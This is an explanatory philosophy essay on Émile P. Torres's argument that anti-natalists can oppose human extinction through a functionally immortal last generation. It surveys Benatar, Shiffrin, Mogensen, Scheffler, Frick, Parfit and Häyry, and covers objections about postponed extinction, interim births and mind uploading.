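# Émile P. Torres on whether anti-natalists can oppose human extinction

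## Why does opposing procreation seem to mean accepting human extinction?

Anti-natalism is the view that it is morally wrong to bring new people into existence. If nobody has children, humanity will die out, so anti-natalists seem to have to accept human extinction.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, has argued that a person can oppose both procreation and extinction, a position Torres called no-extinction anti-natalism. In *Can anti-natalists oppose human extinction?*, published in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* under the name Phil Torres, Torres (2020) imagined a last generation that life-extending technology keeps alive indefinitely. Humanity would then survive without anyone needing to have children. The best-known anti-natalist, by contrast, thinks extinction would be better and does not regret it as a side effect of his view.

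Opposing procreation seems to mean accepting extinction partly because "anti-natalism" is used in two ways. Thaddeus Metz, in *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar's Better Never to Have Been*, uses it for the view that procreation is always wrong to some degree, and often wrong all things considered, which is a claim about an act. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses it for a ranking of outcomes, on which a future where humans go extinct is morally better than one where they survive for a very long time, even if the extra people would have been happy. Roberts's usage would settle by definition whether anti-natalists can oppose extinction. On Metz's usage, which Torres shares, it takes an argument to get from "creating people is wrong" to "a world without people would be better."

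### Benatar's asymmetry

Most of the debate is about an argument by David Benatar, a South African moral philosopher. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he held that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, and that it would be better if humanity died out by ceasing to have children. He starts by comparing a person's existence with that same person never existing.

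| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, since nobody is deprived of it |

The left-hand column is uncontroversial. The right-hand column is Benatar's asymmetry. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, Benatar explained that he uses "good" and "not bad" comparatively in this column. Absent pain is good in that it is better than the pain the person would have had, and absent pleasure is not bad in that it is no worse than the pleasure the person would have had. He regards both absences as neutral in themselves.

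Suppose a life would contain 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. Subtracting the pain from the pleasure gives +80, and since a person who never exists scores zero, the life looks well worth creating. Benatar instead compares existing with never existing separately for pain and for pleasure. Existing brings 10 units of pain and never existing brings none, so never existing has an advantage. Existing also brings 90 units of pleasure, but their absence would have been no worse, so existing has no advantage. On this comparison never existing is preferable, whatever the amounts, even if the life would contain nine million units of pleasure and one pinprick.

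A natural objection is that the bottom right-hand cell should contain a zero, and that 90 is more than zero. Benatar answers that putting a zero there assumes that pleasure is an advantage over its absence, which is the point in dispute. He illustrates with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy lacks the capacity for quick recovery but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but it gives Sick no real advantage over Healthy, who doesn't need it. Skott Brill objected that quick recovery is only a means to something else, while pleasure is good in itself. Benatar replied that although pleasure is good for the beings who have it, it doesn't follow that the world is better for containing them.

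Why accept the right-hand column at all? Benatar's main reason is that it explains four judgements which he thinks most people already make:

- We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child on the ground that the child will benefit, and not strange to refrain on the ground that the child will suffer.
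- Someone who has created a suffering child can regret it for the child's sake. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, having failed to create a happy one.
- We are sad about people who suffer far away, and we shed no tears over the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island or planet.

Benatar's critics mostly accept at least the first judgement but explain it differently. David Boonin, for instance, thinks a happy child would be better off for existing, but that a couple who decline to conceive it do no wrong, because they have not made things worse for any actual person. As Benatar points out, this explains the judgement about duty but not the others, which concern what is good for people and what it makes sense to regret. If the happy child really would have been better off, it should not be odd to have it for its own sake. This is a good reply,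 but its strength depends on how confident one is in those other judgements, and Brill suggests that perhaps we should regret the happy people who never came to exist.

The asymmetry shows, at most, that coming into existence is a harm, not how large the harm is. Benatar addresses its size with a second argument, about the quality of human life. People recall good experiences more readily than bad ones, adapt to misfortune, and judge their lives against other people's, which leads them to overlook hardships everyone shares. He concludes that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe, and that parents play a kind of Russian roulette in which the child bears the risk.

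### Shiffrin on harm without consent

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin reached a similar conclusion in 1999 without relying on the table or a gloomy view of life. She was writing about lawsuits in which a child with a painful congenital condition seeks damages from the people responsible for his existence. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, 'Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm'*, a handout for a 2012 course in the philosophy of law, contrasts her argument with the usual view that a child who is glad to be alive, and who could not have existed without the condition, has suffered no harm overall. On this view, the child is like a drowning man whose rescuer breaks his arm, and who has no complaint because being rescued was worth a broken arm.

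Shiffrin thinks the comparison fails because the rescuer averts something worse. She holds that one may generally inflict a lesser harm on people without their consent to spare them a greater one, but not to give them a "pure benefit", her term for a benefit that doesn't consist in preventing or removing a harm. For example, one may burn someone's arm to stop his face from burning, but it is much less clear that one may burn it to make his face staggeringly attractive. In her main example, a man called Wealthy wants to give away gold bars and can do it only by dropping them from the air, and one of them breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Shiffrin holds that Unlucky may claim damages even if he ends up better off.

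Shiffrin argues that procreation resembles the falling gold. People who never exist are in no trouble, so creating them does not rescue them. Every life brings substantial burdens, and the person who will bear them cannot agree to them beforehand. She writes that this is "not a feature of exceptional or aberrant procreation, but of all procreation."

The example may be partly unfair. As the lecturer notes, a man who drops gold on a crowd risks killing someone, which would be wrong whatever the gold was worth. Without that danger, the case is less clear. David DeGrazia, whose objection appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, adds that parents often put children through hard training in music or athletics for the sake of a pure benefit, and few people think this wrong. A defender of Shiffrin could reply that those children already exist and have parents with some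 standing to decide for them. Shiffrin appears unwilling to conclude that procreation is always wrong, but Singh (2012) takes the argument that far in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, defending it against the objection that most people go on to endorse their own creation.

The phrase "the harm-benefit asymmetry" in the title of Torres's paper could refer to Benatar's argument or Shiffrin's. Benatar presents his asymmetry as one between pleasures and pains, and between benefits and harms more generally. In discussions of Shiffrin, the phrase means that not harming people matters more than benefiting them. Torres cites both philosophers and does not define the phrase in the abstract. The most likely reading is the broad idea the two arguments share, that harms and benefits count differently when we ask whether to create someone, though this is a reconstruction.

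### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

Benatar rejects pro-mortalism, the view that death is usually better than continuing to live, although it might seem to follow from the anti-natalist claim that existence is bad. He thinks the phrase "a life worth living" conflates two questions, whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing, and that they have different standards.

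The difference arises because someone who doesn't exist has no interest in coming to exist that could weigh against the harms ahead. Someone who does exist normally has a strong interest in continuing to live, which only a great deal of suffering can outweigh. Benatar considers a missing limb, for example, reason enough not to start a life but nowhere near reason enough to end one. He compares the two standards to those used in marking a student's essay. An examiner can use a single scale, with 100% at the top, and still require a much higher mark for a first than for a pass.

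Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that Benatar's asymmetry favors death over continued life for the same reason it favors never existing. They reasoned that when a person dies, the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad. Benatar answers that death deprives the person who was alive of the pleasures they would have had. Followers of Epicurus deny that death harms the one who dies. But if they are right, Benatar says, pro-mortalism is not alarming, and everyone will have to accept that killing people doesn't harm them.

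That seems enough to keep the asymmetry from implying that we should choose death. His argument about the quality of life is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because the worse he says ordinary lives are, the harder it is to see why most of them are worth continuing. He can reply that the worst of a life may already be over or still be far off, so it is reasonable to go on today. It is doubtful that this covers most people, and Leak (2026) still describes the question as unresolved in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*

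### How Benatar gets from births to extinction

For Benatar, every human life contains some pain, so creating anyone is a harm. The longer humanity lasts, the more people are harmed in this way. If humanity died out, he thinks the people who would never exist would lose nothing, because the absence of pleasure is not bad when nobody misses it. Extinction therefore has an advantage over survival, and no matching disadvantage for the people who would never exist.

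Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which something or someone kills the existing people, from dying-extinction, in which people live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He thinks killing-extinction wrongs people by cutting short lives that are worth continuing. When he calls extinction better, he means dying-extinction, as he reminded McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett when they read his remarks as an argument for suicide.

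Dying-extinction would also harm people. In a passage reproduced in Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018), an essay scornful of the movement, Benatar concedes that the last people would watch "the structures of society" gradually break down, with no younger generation to grow the crops, run the hospitals or bury the dead. He is therefore willing to consider phasing humanity out over several generations. But he still thinks extinction would be a better state of affairs, and treats the hardship as a drawback of getting there.

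### Mogensen's objection

Andreas Mogensen thinks the inference fails even if every cell of the table is correct. *Do not go gentle* (Mogensen 2021) begins with a version of the asymmetry for whole populations: adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse in one respect, while adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. Nils Holtug had argued that this favours extinction, because a few of the billions of people yet to come will surely be miserable, and their misery counts against creating them, while the happiness of all the others "would count for nothing".

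Holtug's reasoning needs a premise he doesn't state, that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Philosophers call this the Decomposition Principle. It would be simple arithmetic if "neutral" meant "worth exactly zero", but it can't mean that. Suppose a world has one person at a welfare level of 5, and we could add a second person at either 5 or 6. If adding a good life left a world's value unchanged, both larger worlds would be exactly as good as the original, and so exactly as good as each other. But the world where the second person is at 6 is better for that person and worse for nobody. So a defender of the asymmetry has to say that a world with an extra good life is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the same world without it.

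Neutrality of this sort behaves strangely, as three possible futures show.

| Future | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The mixed future is plausibly better than the modest one, since the second person loses 2 and the third gains 4. The modest future differs from extinction only by two lives worth living, so by the asymmetry extinction is not better than it. If extinction were better than the mixed future, it would also have to be better than the modest one, which has just been ruled out. So extinction is not better than the mixed future, even though the mixed future contains a miserable life, because the neutral life has offset the bad one. The economist and philosopher John Broome, who first noticed this effect, called such neutrality "greedy" and took it as a reason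 to give up the idea that good lives are neutral. Mogensen gives up the Decomposition Principle instead.

He then applies the same test to a single life. Davina is a possible person who might never exist. If she does exist, she might live through two periods at a level of 1 each, with no suffering, or through a blissful first period at 5 and a second at −1. Benatar has said that we should be indifferent between a wholly painless life and never existing. But the life with bliss and a little suffering seems better than the painless one. If never existing were better still, it would also be better than the painless life, which Benatar denies. So Benatar cannot hold that never existing is better than every life with some pain in it. The same argument applies to the life with 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain when we compare it with a painless life containing 5 units of pleasure.

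Benatar's 2012 paper came too early to answer Mogensen, but Benatar could draw on two passages in it. In one he tells Metz, who had argued that the amounts of pleasure and pain must matter, that once we accept the verdicts in the table, the conclusion follows whatever the amounts. Against Mogensen, this only repeats the disputed step. More usefully, Benatar suggests in reply to Rivka Weinberg that balancing harms against benefits may be reasonable within a life, while avoiding harm takes priority when we are creating one. He could then deny that the blissful life is the better one to create, even if Davina, once alive, would be glad to have it. But it is hard to accept that a parent able to choose would have to give a child a flat, painless existence rather than decades of joy and one toothache. Benatar himself also describes the priority of avoiding harm as a different route to anti-natalism,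 so his argument would no longer rest on the asymmetry alone.

Mogensen's objection therefore seriously weakens the argument from the asymmetry to extinction, and it weakens the argument from the asymmetry to anti-natalism just as much. It doesn't affect Benatar's claims about the quality of life. If most lives are as bad as he says, there may be too few good ones for the objection to work. It also doesn't affect Shiffrin's complaint, which is about what procreators do to a particular person without asking and doesn't depend on ranking populations.

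But for the same reason, an argument like Shiffrin's doesn't imply that an empty world would be better. Gerald Harrison, who makes a similar anti-natalist argument, holds that a duty exists only if breaking it would wrong someone. On his view, we therefore have a duty not to create people who will suffer, but no duty to create people who will be happy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that an end to new lives would be a bad state of affairs, even if it is bad for nobody, but he thinks it would be wrong to prevent it by having children.

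## How does Torres propose to oppose both births and extinction?

An anti-natalist like Harrison regrets extinction but thinks it wrong to prevent it by having children. Torres proposed preventing it by making the last generation functionally immortal, meaning that technology would let its members live indefinitely. They would not die of old age, though an accident or a murderer could still kill them. This would reconcile the two claims of Torres's no-extinction anti-natalism, that humanity's continued survival is something to value and that procreation is morally wrong.

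The argument can be reconstructed in six steps:

1. Humanity's continued survival is valuable.
2. Creating new people is morally wrong.
3. Humanity survives as long as some human beings are alive.
4. Life-extending technology could keep the members of a last generation alive indefinitely.
5. So humanity could survive without anyone creating new people (from 3 and 4).
6. So a person can accept both 1 and 2, and there is a possible future that satisfies both.

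Torres concluded only that opposing births is consistent with opposing extinction. Torres addressed the argument to people who already believe that procreation is immoral, and asked them to take the position seriously.

The two claims are logically consistent even without the technology. The first is about what has value and the second is about what people may do, and morality sometimes forbids the only means to a good result. Most people think it would be good if five dying patients got the organs they need, but wrong to kill a healthy visitor to supply them. The last generation adds a future in which nobody has to choose between the two claims, which requires only that step 4 be possible.

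People could act on the position only if the treatments became available while there were still people to take them. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, accept the conceptual point but decline to estimate the odds of this happening. On their account, a person can consistently abstain from having children and hope that the treatments arrive in time. Human trials so far have had much smaller aims. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, gave healthy older adults low weekly doses of the drug rapamycin for 48 weeks and found no significant change in visceral fat, its main measure, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain.

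The idea of combining immortality with childlessness is older than Torres's paper. Häyry and Sukenick trace it to the bioethicist John Harris, who defended life extension against the worry that people who never died would overpopulate the planet by answering that we could forbid them to have children. Harris treated childlessness as a sacrifice for the sake of immortality, whereas Torres starts from childlessness and needs immortality so that humanity can survive without births.

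### Why want humanity to survive?

The philosophers Torres cites include Samuel Scheffler, Johann Frick and Derek Parfit, who give quite different reasons for caring whether humanity goes on.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, by which he means other people living on after one's own death, asked his audience to suppose that they would live a normal span but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after they died. He thought few of us would dismiss this on the ground that we wouldn't be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. He also thought most of us would be dismayed without first weighing the end of torture and genocide against the end of love and joy. He explains this reaction by "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last.

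He also thought that the news would change how people lived before the asteroid came. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and most of its value lies in sparing many people over a long time, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid might well lose the motivation to continue. The same goes for much political activism, and for efforts to reform institutions or protect the environment. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the published lectures, adds that this demoralisation is understandable however one feels about one's own death, because it responds to a different catastrophe.

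The asteroid would also kill everyone's surviving friends and children, so it is hard to tell how much of the dismay is about humanity. Scheffler's second case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes that complication by having the human race become infertile. According to a lecture handout's summary (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019), nobody dies early, but people still lose interest in things. That infertile world is very nearly the one we would get if everyone accepted anti-natalism and nothing else changed.

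Functional immortality would solve much of this problem. A cure for cancer would go on benefiting people for thousands of years, and their friends and institutions would still be there. Traditions would benefit less. According to the handout, Scheffler thinks that taking part in a tradition lets us see ourselves as "custodians" of values for the future, and a last generation would have no successors to keep them for. In the book that grew out of the lectures, Scheffler also argued that people who never died could not value things as we do, because so much of valuing depends on having limited time. Functional immortality leaves death possible, so this argument doesn't fully apply, but it is a reason to doubt that he would welcome the plan.

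Scheffler describes attitudes that he and many others share, without claiming that everyone has them. He finds it implausible that they rest on a belief that human existence has enormous impersonal value. His description is enough for (a), which Torres states as something people can value. But on Scheffler's account, valuing something normally includes seeing reasons to act for its sake, and the obvious way to keep humanity going is to have children, which (b) rules out. Without longer lives, a no-extinction anti-natalist could work to prevent wars and pandemics, but would still have to let humanity die out.

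In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal. Torres cannot use this reason, because it would make every happy child a reason to procreate. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth valuing for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the fitting response. This suits Torres much better, because someone who values humanity in this way can regard extra happy lives as neutral, just as a conservationist can want tigers to survive without thinking that each additional tiger improves the world.

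Frick's second reason does challenge step 3. *‘Humanity’*, an essay on the word's meaning, notes that Frick ends by asking what "the survival of humanity" means and gives no positive answer. It suggests that most people, when pressed, treat humanity as more like a corporate body than the set of all living humans, much as a university is something besides its present students. If childhood and the succession of generations are part of what makes humanity valuable, a few billion people who never age would preserve only some of that value. Torres claims only that the last generation would avoid "biological extinction", a claim that is easier to defend. Still, a world where people go on writing music and arguing about politics seems to keep most of what Frick wants to protect, even if it has no children.

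Parfit considered a case close to Torres's, in which we discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses to do this, and human history ends when the last of us dies. Parfit thought it deeply mistaken to deny that this would be bad, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. He replied to pessimists who think it wrong to inflict life's suffering on children that our successors would be able to prevent most of it. So Parfit's reason for wanting humanity to survive comes with a reason to doubt (b). An anti-natalist who objects to creating people even when their lives will go well could accept the first reason without the second, but would then need the last generation to live far longer than a thousand years and achieve what Parfit expected of our successors.

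### Which objections to procreation leave room for survival?

Some grounds for (b) fit with (a) much better than others. The comparison below does not come from Torres's paper.

Objections about what procreators do to the person they create are the easiest to combine with opposition to extinction. Shiffrin's argument is of this kind if one takes it as far as Singh does. A person could accept it and still think that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened. The same is true of the philosopher Julio Cabrera's argument, which Häyry and Sukenick interpret as saying that parents treat their children as mere means by bringing them into a life the parents will inevitably manipulate and control. Neither objection arises in a generation where nobody is born.

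More surprisingly, Benatar's asymmetry alone gives him no reason to oppose functional immortality. If nobody has children, nobody will be harmed by coming into existence, whether the last generation dies at eighty or lives for ten thousand years. Benatar thinks that most people who already exist have lives worth continuing, and his view of death gives him some reason to favour immortality. But he still lacks a reason to value humanity's survival beyond the interests of the survivors. His argument about the quality of life also counts against immortality, since more years of a bad life would mean more of what makes it bad.

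Torres's proposal conflicts directly with the view that human existence is bad overall. Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, argues that if being human is on balance bad for us, because of some evil that our existence brings about, we have a collective duty to stop creating people, provided that stopping doesn't produce more of that evil. A last generation that never aged would suffer that evil for millennia. Negative utilitarians, who think the only aim is to minimise suffering, face a similar problem, as do anti-natalists who mainly object to what humans do to other species. People with these views could want the last generation to survive for some other purpose, such as relieving the suffering of wild animals. But someone who thinks an empty world would be positively good has no evident reason to want humanity to survive for its own sake.

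Häyry and Sukenick reach a related result through the doctrine of double effect, which holds that an act with a good outcome and a bad one can be permissible if, among other conditions, the agent doesn't intend the bad one. They ask whether anti-natalists would avoid causing extinction if they could. Someone who objects to childbearing because giving birth harms women could try to avoid extinction by investing in artificial wombs. But they think most modern anti-natalists are moved by how bad future lives would be, and for them avoiding extinction "does not appear to be a logical solution." Torres's last generation is a good test of whether an anti-natalist wants to avoid extinction, because it would end births without ending humanity. An anti-natalist who has no interest in it, even assuming it would work, probably never regarded extinction as a regrettable side effect.

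### Does a very long life only postpone extinction?

Häyry and Sukenick direct their main objection at Lawrence Anton, an anti-natalist activist and video blogger, but it applies equally to Torres. In a 2021 debate, Anton imagined a serum that stops people dying of old age but doesn't protect them from being killed. He had no problem with people taking it if they did so voluntarily and sensibly and could opt out afterwards. He thought taking it would probably conflict with a pro-extinction view, since it deliberately prolongs the species' existence, but not with opposing procreation.

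Anton claims less than Torres does. He wants a movement that opposes procreation without making extinction a goal, though he accepts that its success would very likely lead to extinction. He permits immortality without claiming, as Torres does, that humanity's survival is valuable. It would therefore be a bigger problem for Torres's position if the serum didn't work as hoped.

The objection is that such technology "postpones rather than prevents the extinction of the species." People who don't age still die from accidents and violence, and Häyry and Sukenick write that without births to replace them, humanity will eventually die out.

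A simple model shows how long that might take. Suppose nobody ages or has children, and each person has the same independent chance *p* of dying in any year. Starting from *N* people, the expected number alive after *t* years is *N*(1 − *p*)^*t*. This number halves every ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*) years and reaches one after ln *N* / −ln(1 − *p*) years. For 8 billion people, this gives the following.

| Yearly risk of death | Time for the population to halve | Time until one survivor is expected |
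|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | about 22,800 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 years | about 228,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,314 years | about 2.28 million years |

The size of the starting population makes little difference. Doubling it to 16 billion would add only one more halving, or 693 years at the highest risk in the table. Safety matters far more, since cutting the risk to a tenth lets the last generation survive about ten times as long.

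By choosing the term "functional immortality", Torres already concedes that people would go on dying. Torres could reply that having children only postpones extinction too. No species can outlast every possible catastrophe, and Häyry remarks elsewhere that the physical world isn't eternal. If survival has to mean survival forever, nobody can have it, and the anti-natalist is no worse off than anyone else. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the dispute then becomes about how long is long enough. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, so another 22,800 would be fairly short by comparison. That would probably satisfy someone who holds (a) for Scheffler's reason, since most of the projects people now care about would have ample time, but it would not satisfy Parfit, who was thinking of millions of years or more.

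Torres could also reply that the yearly risk of death need not stay constant. Everyone will eventually die if it never falls below some fixed level, however small, but some people might never die if it keeps falling fast enough. If it started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every century, the yearly risks would add up to only about 0.145 over the whole future, and about 87% of people would never die. But this seems little more than a mathematical possibility, because after 3,000 years the risk would have to be around one in a trillion and keep falling, with no minimum set by murder, earthquakes or the death of the Sun.

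A bigger difficulty is that a last generation can't replace the people it loses. The model treats deaths as independent, but a war or an engineered pandemic could kill most people at once. If a disaster killed 99% of humanity, the 80 million survivors could rebuild the population in a few centuries by having children. But without births their number could never grow, and at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, the disaster would shorten the last generation's expected future by about 4,600 years. The postponement objection therefore doesn't refute Torres's claim that (a) and (b) are compatible, but it does show that anyone who holds both accepts a shorter and less secure future for humanity. That matters most to those who value survival because of what the distant future might contain.

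Häyry and Sukenick still see some use in the idea. They list "The Big Orange Button", their name for ending births while medicine keeps the living alive, among the ways people might stop reproducing. Extinction frightens many people, and Häyry and Sukenick think delaying it could make giving up children easier to accept.

### The right to die

In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024), Häyry considers biological immortality as a possible form of anti-natalism. He would be pleased if nobody had children and has no qualms about voluntary extinction, so he is not looking for a way to save the species. He counts people who live on without creating anyone as genuine anti-natalists, and he finds no decisive fault in the arrangement as long as they have a right to die, perhaps with medical help. Without that right, the arrangement would still be anti-natalist by definition, but he would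 reject it because it could condemn people to a futile existence with no decent way out. He expects medicine to extend lifespans to somewhat more than a thousand years at best. He prefers his own position, which is to end the reproduction of humans and of animals kept for production.

Häyry's condition is close to Anton's requirement that people be able to opt out, and it should matter even more to an anti-natalist who relies on consent. If it is wrong to impose life on people who haven't agreed to it, it is hard to see how it could be right to make them keep living after they have asked to stop. Someone who accepts (b) for Shiffrin's reason therefore also has to accept the right to die.

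That right would shorten humanity's future. If one person in a thousand chose to die each year, on top of the one in a thousand who died by accident or violence, the population would halve about every 346 years and the expected number of survivors would fall to one after about 11,400 years. The strain between the right to die and (a) would grow as the numbers fell, because one person's decision to die makes almost no difference to how long humanity lasts when there are 8 billion people, but a large difference when there are only ten. Those who valued humanity's survival would then have a reason to want the others to stay alive. They could ask the others to stay, and the others could refuse, but forcing them would mean imposing life on adults, which they think it wrong to do to children.

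## Would the plan still require creating new people?

Torres's plan is supposed to keep humanity going without births, but it might still involve creating new people. Torres names two ways this could happen in the abstract. People might have to keep having children until life-extending technology arrives, and some methods of living indefinitely might replace their users with new people. Either would conflict with (b), the claim that procreation is wrong. The details below are a reconstruction that draws on philosophers Torres cites and several others.

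### Births while the technology is missing

If everyone stopped having children today, the technology would have to arrive while some of today's children were still alive. That allows about one lifetime, and in practice less. After 45 years nobody would be under 45, and close to half of the people now living would have died. After 65 years the youngest scientist would have reached retirement age. Quillette's essay predicts crumbling infrastructure and lawlessness once births stop, and asks Benatar who would bear the brunt of them. The same question is just as difficult for Torres, whose last generation would have to make one of the hardest discoveries in medicine while its own workforce disappeared.

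If births continue at the current rate, which the United Nations puts at a little over 130 million a year, the number of people created grows quickly. But humanity could survive on far fewer births. To stay stable, a population needs yearly births roughly equal to its size divided by its life expectancy, so a million births a year could sustain 80 million people who live to 80.

| Births per year | People created in 50 years | People created in 200 years |
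|---|---|---|
| 130 million, about the current rate | 6.5 billion | 26 billion |
| 1 million, enough to sustain 80 million people | 50 million | 200 million |
| None | 0 | 0, and nobody is left unless the technology arrived in time |

The figure of 26 billion is probably too high, since the UN expects births to fall during this century. Cutting births to a million a year would avoid more than 99% of them, though 80 million people would presumably take longer to find the treatments than 8 billion would. Even then, 50 million is a lot of people to wrong. An anti-natalist who thinks that no purpose can justify creating someone has to choose the bottom row and hope it works. Anyone else has to name a purpose and explain why it justifies creating people.

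### Could a good enough future justify the interim births?

Benatar faces a version of the same problem. Phasing humanity out gradually would leave far fewer people to face the collapse at the end, but it requires creating the generations in between, partly for the benefit of others. Singh (2018), in *Life, Procreation, and Transcendence*, quotes Benatar's condition that creating new generations "could only possibly be acceptable" if the aim were to phase people out, whereas Torres's interim births would have the opposite aim.

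In an interview, Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, Benatar rejects the broader idea that the misery of a last generation is a reason to have children. He compares it to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation of sufferers has to produce another to avoid the suffering of being last. The comparison fits Torres's plan less well than it fits ordinary procreation, because if the treatments arrived, the last people born would need no successors and nobody would suffer in this way. If the treatments never arrived, the plan would have been a Ponzi scheme all along, and the people who started it could not have known this in advance.

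Singh had earlier extended Shiffrin's argument to all procreation, but now calls himself a "recovering anti-natalist." He still grants that creating people is wrong insofar as it harms them, but denies that harm settles the matter. He argues that humans have dignity because they can care about valuable things, and that they are caretakers of a world that would lose something irreplaceable without them. He concludes that we have a duty to prevent extinction, though other duties could outweigh it. He proposes a "phased evolution" instead of phased extinction. Several generations of ordinary or partly enhanced people would be born, with the help of embryo screening, until technology had removed most of the suffering from human life. He thinks births may be permissible only if they serve that transition.

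This would give Torres a fairly narrow defence of interim births if life extension took the place of enhancement. Singh accepts that dignity supports a general rule against letting humanity die out, but that it doesn't by itself justify a particular couple having a child when extinction is no threat. With 130 million births a year, humanity's survival doesn't depend on any particular one. His argument might cover the million births in the middle row of the table, but not the other 129 million.

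It is also unclear why the permission to create people would ever end. If preventing extinction can outweigh the wrong of creating people before the treatments arrive, it could still do so afterwards, because a last generation that can't replace its dead would remain vulnerable to disasters. Torres would have to hold that births become wrong again once humanity can last a long time without them, even if it would last longer with them. Häyry and Sukenick use the name "selective pronatalism" for views that condemn births only temporarily or only for some people. Here the permission would come first and the ban later, but the name still seems fair for a view that calls for children now.

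*Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism* (Gould 2021) gives a different reason to delay extinction. Some futurists think humanity should hand over to artificial minds and then go extinct gracefully. If they are right, Gould suggests, we may be obliged to survive until those minds exist. Benatar's asymmetry concerns minds like ours, and coming into existence might not harm a mind of a very different kind. The good of such minds could then outweigh the harm of the human births needed to keep humanity going until they exist.

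Gould's argument is not much of a threat to Benatar, who would still count each of those human births as a harm to the person created, however wonderful the later minds were. Those minds also would lose nothing by never existing. The argument works better against people who think the absence of good lives is a loss, but they have less reason to be anti-natalists. It would also be an odd argument for Torres to borrow, since it supports humanity's survival only until its replacements arrive, and making the replacements may count as creating people.

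Benatar has a good example against defending present births by pointing to a better future. Farsight's interviewer asked him whether a neural implant that signalled injury without pain would undo his conclusion. He asked in return whether it would justify having children in the meantime. For hundreds of thousands of years, parents knew that a child who needed a tooth pulled or a limb amputated would have to endure it awake. An ancient optimist might have correctly predicted anaesthesia, but Benatar doubts that this could have justified creating one generation after another until it came.

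The example is powerful because the prediction came true but did not help the earlier patients. It is less relevant to births after the implant exists. Under Benatar's asymmetry, a wholly painless life would be no worse than never existing, so technology could in principle remove that objection to creating people. But an implant that blocked only bodily pain would leave grief and frustration, and Benatar also counts death as a harm to the person who dies.

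David Pearce, a British philosopher, hopes to get rid of the grief and frustration too. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he proposed using genetic engineering and drugs to abolish all unpleasant experience in humans and other animals. People would move between higher and lower degrees of happiness, and a drop would warn them of danger as pain does now. Pearce agrees with Benatar that suffering matters most, but he thinks anti-natalism defeats itself, because people who refuse to have children leave the next generation to people who don't. Natural selection then works against whatever inclined them to refuse. His argument assumes that this inclination is partly heritable, though people also pick up moral views from books and friends. It is still a real difficulty for Torres, because a generation can be the last only if everyone in it stops having children.

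If Pearce's project succeeded, it would make an ageless life much more attractive and remove the worry that immortality only prolongs a bad existence. But it would also weaken (b), since few of the burdens Shiffrin objects to would remain. A no-extinction anti-natalist might then find that humanity could survive in the ordinary way, by having children.

### Would an upload be the same person?

The other challenge depends on how people stay alive. Treatments that repair the body create no new people, but people who receive them could still die in accidents. Person-uploading, or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer, is appealing partly because it would allow backups.

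A working copy of a human brain is a distant prospect. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, and a working copy would require more than a wiring map.

If uploading works and the upload is conscious, whether it is the same person as the original depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Some philosophers think it is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits. Others think it is bodily continuity, the survival of the same living organism, or at least the same brain. In ordinary life, people almost always have both, but an upload would have only psychological continuity.

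| Procedure | If psychological continuity is what counts | If bodily continuity is what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing brain cells with electronic parts, a few at a time | Same person | Probably someone new in the end, though no single step seems to do it |
| Scanning the brain and destroying it | Same person | The original dies and the upload is someone new |
| Scanning the brain and leaving it intact | At least one of the two is someone new | The upload is someone new |

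The bottom row is the clearest case. The procedure leaves two people where there was one, and they will go on to have different experiences, so on almost any theory it has created somebody. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, extends this reasoning to the row above. If the upload is not you while you are still sitting in the next room, it is hard to see how killing you could turn it into you.

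Chalmers also gives an argument that the person would survive. If 1% of someone's brain were replaced each month with circuits that do the same job, the person would seem to survive the first month and each month after that, and so would still be there after a hundred months. Arguments of this form are risky, since a heap of sand also seems to survive the loss of any one grain, but not the loss of all of them. Chalmers is undecided about destructive uploading but says he would be happy to upload gradually. Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi are more pessimistic. They point out that people, like other objects, normally follow a continuous path through space, whereas an uploaded mind would jump from a skull to a computer, and could jump to several computers at once.

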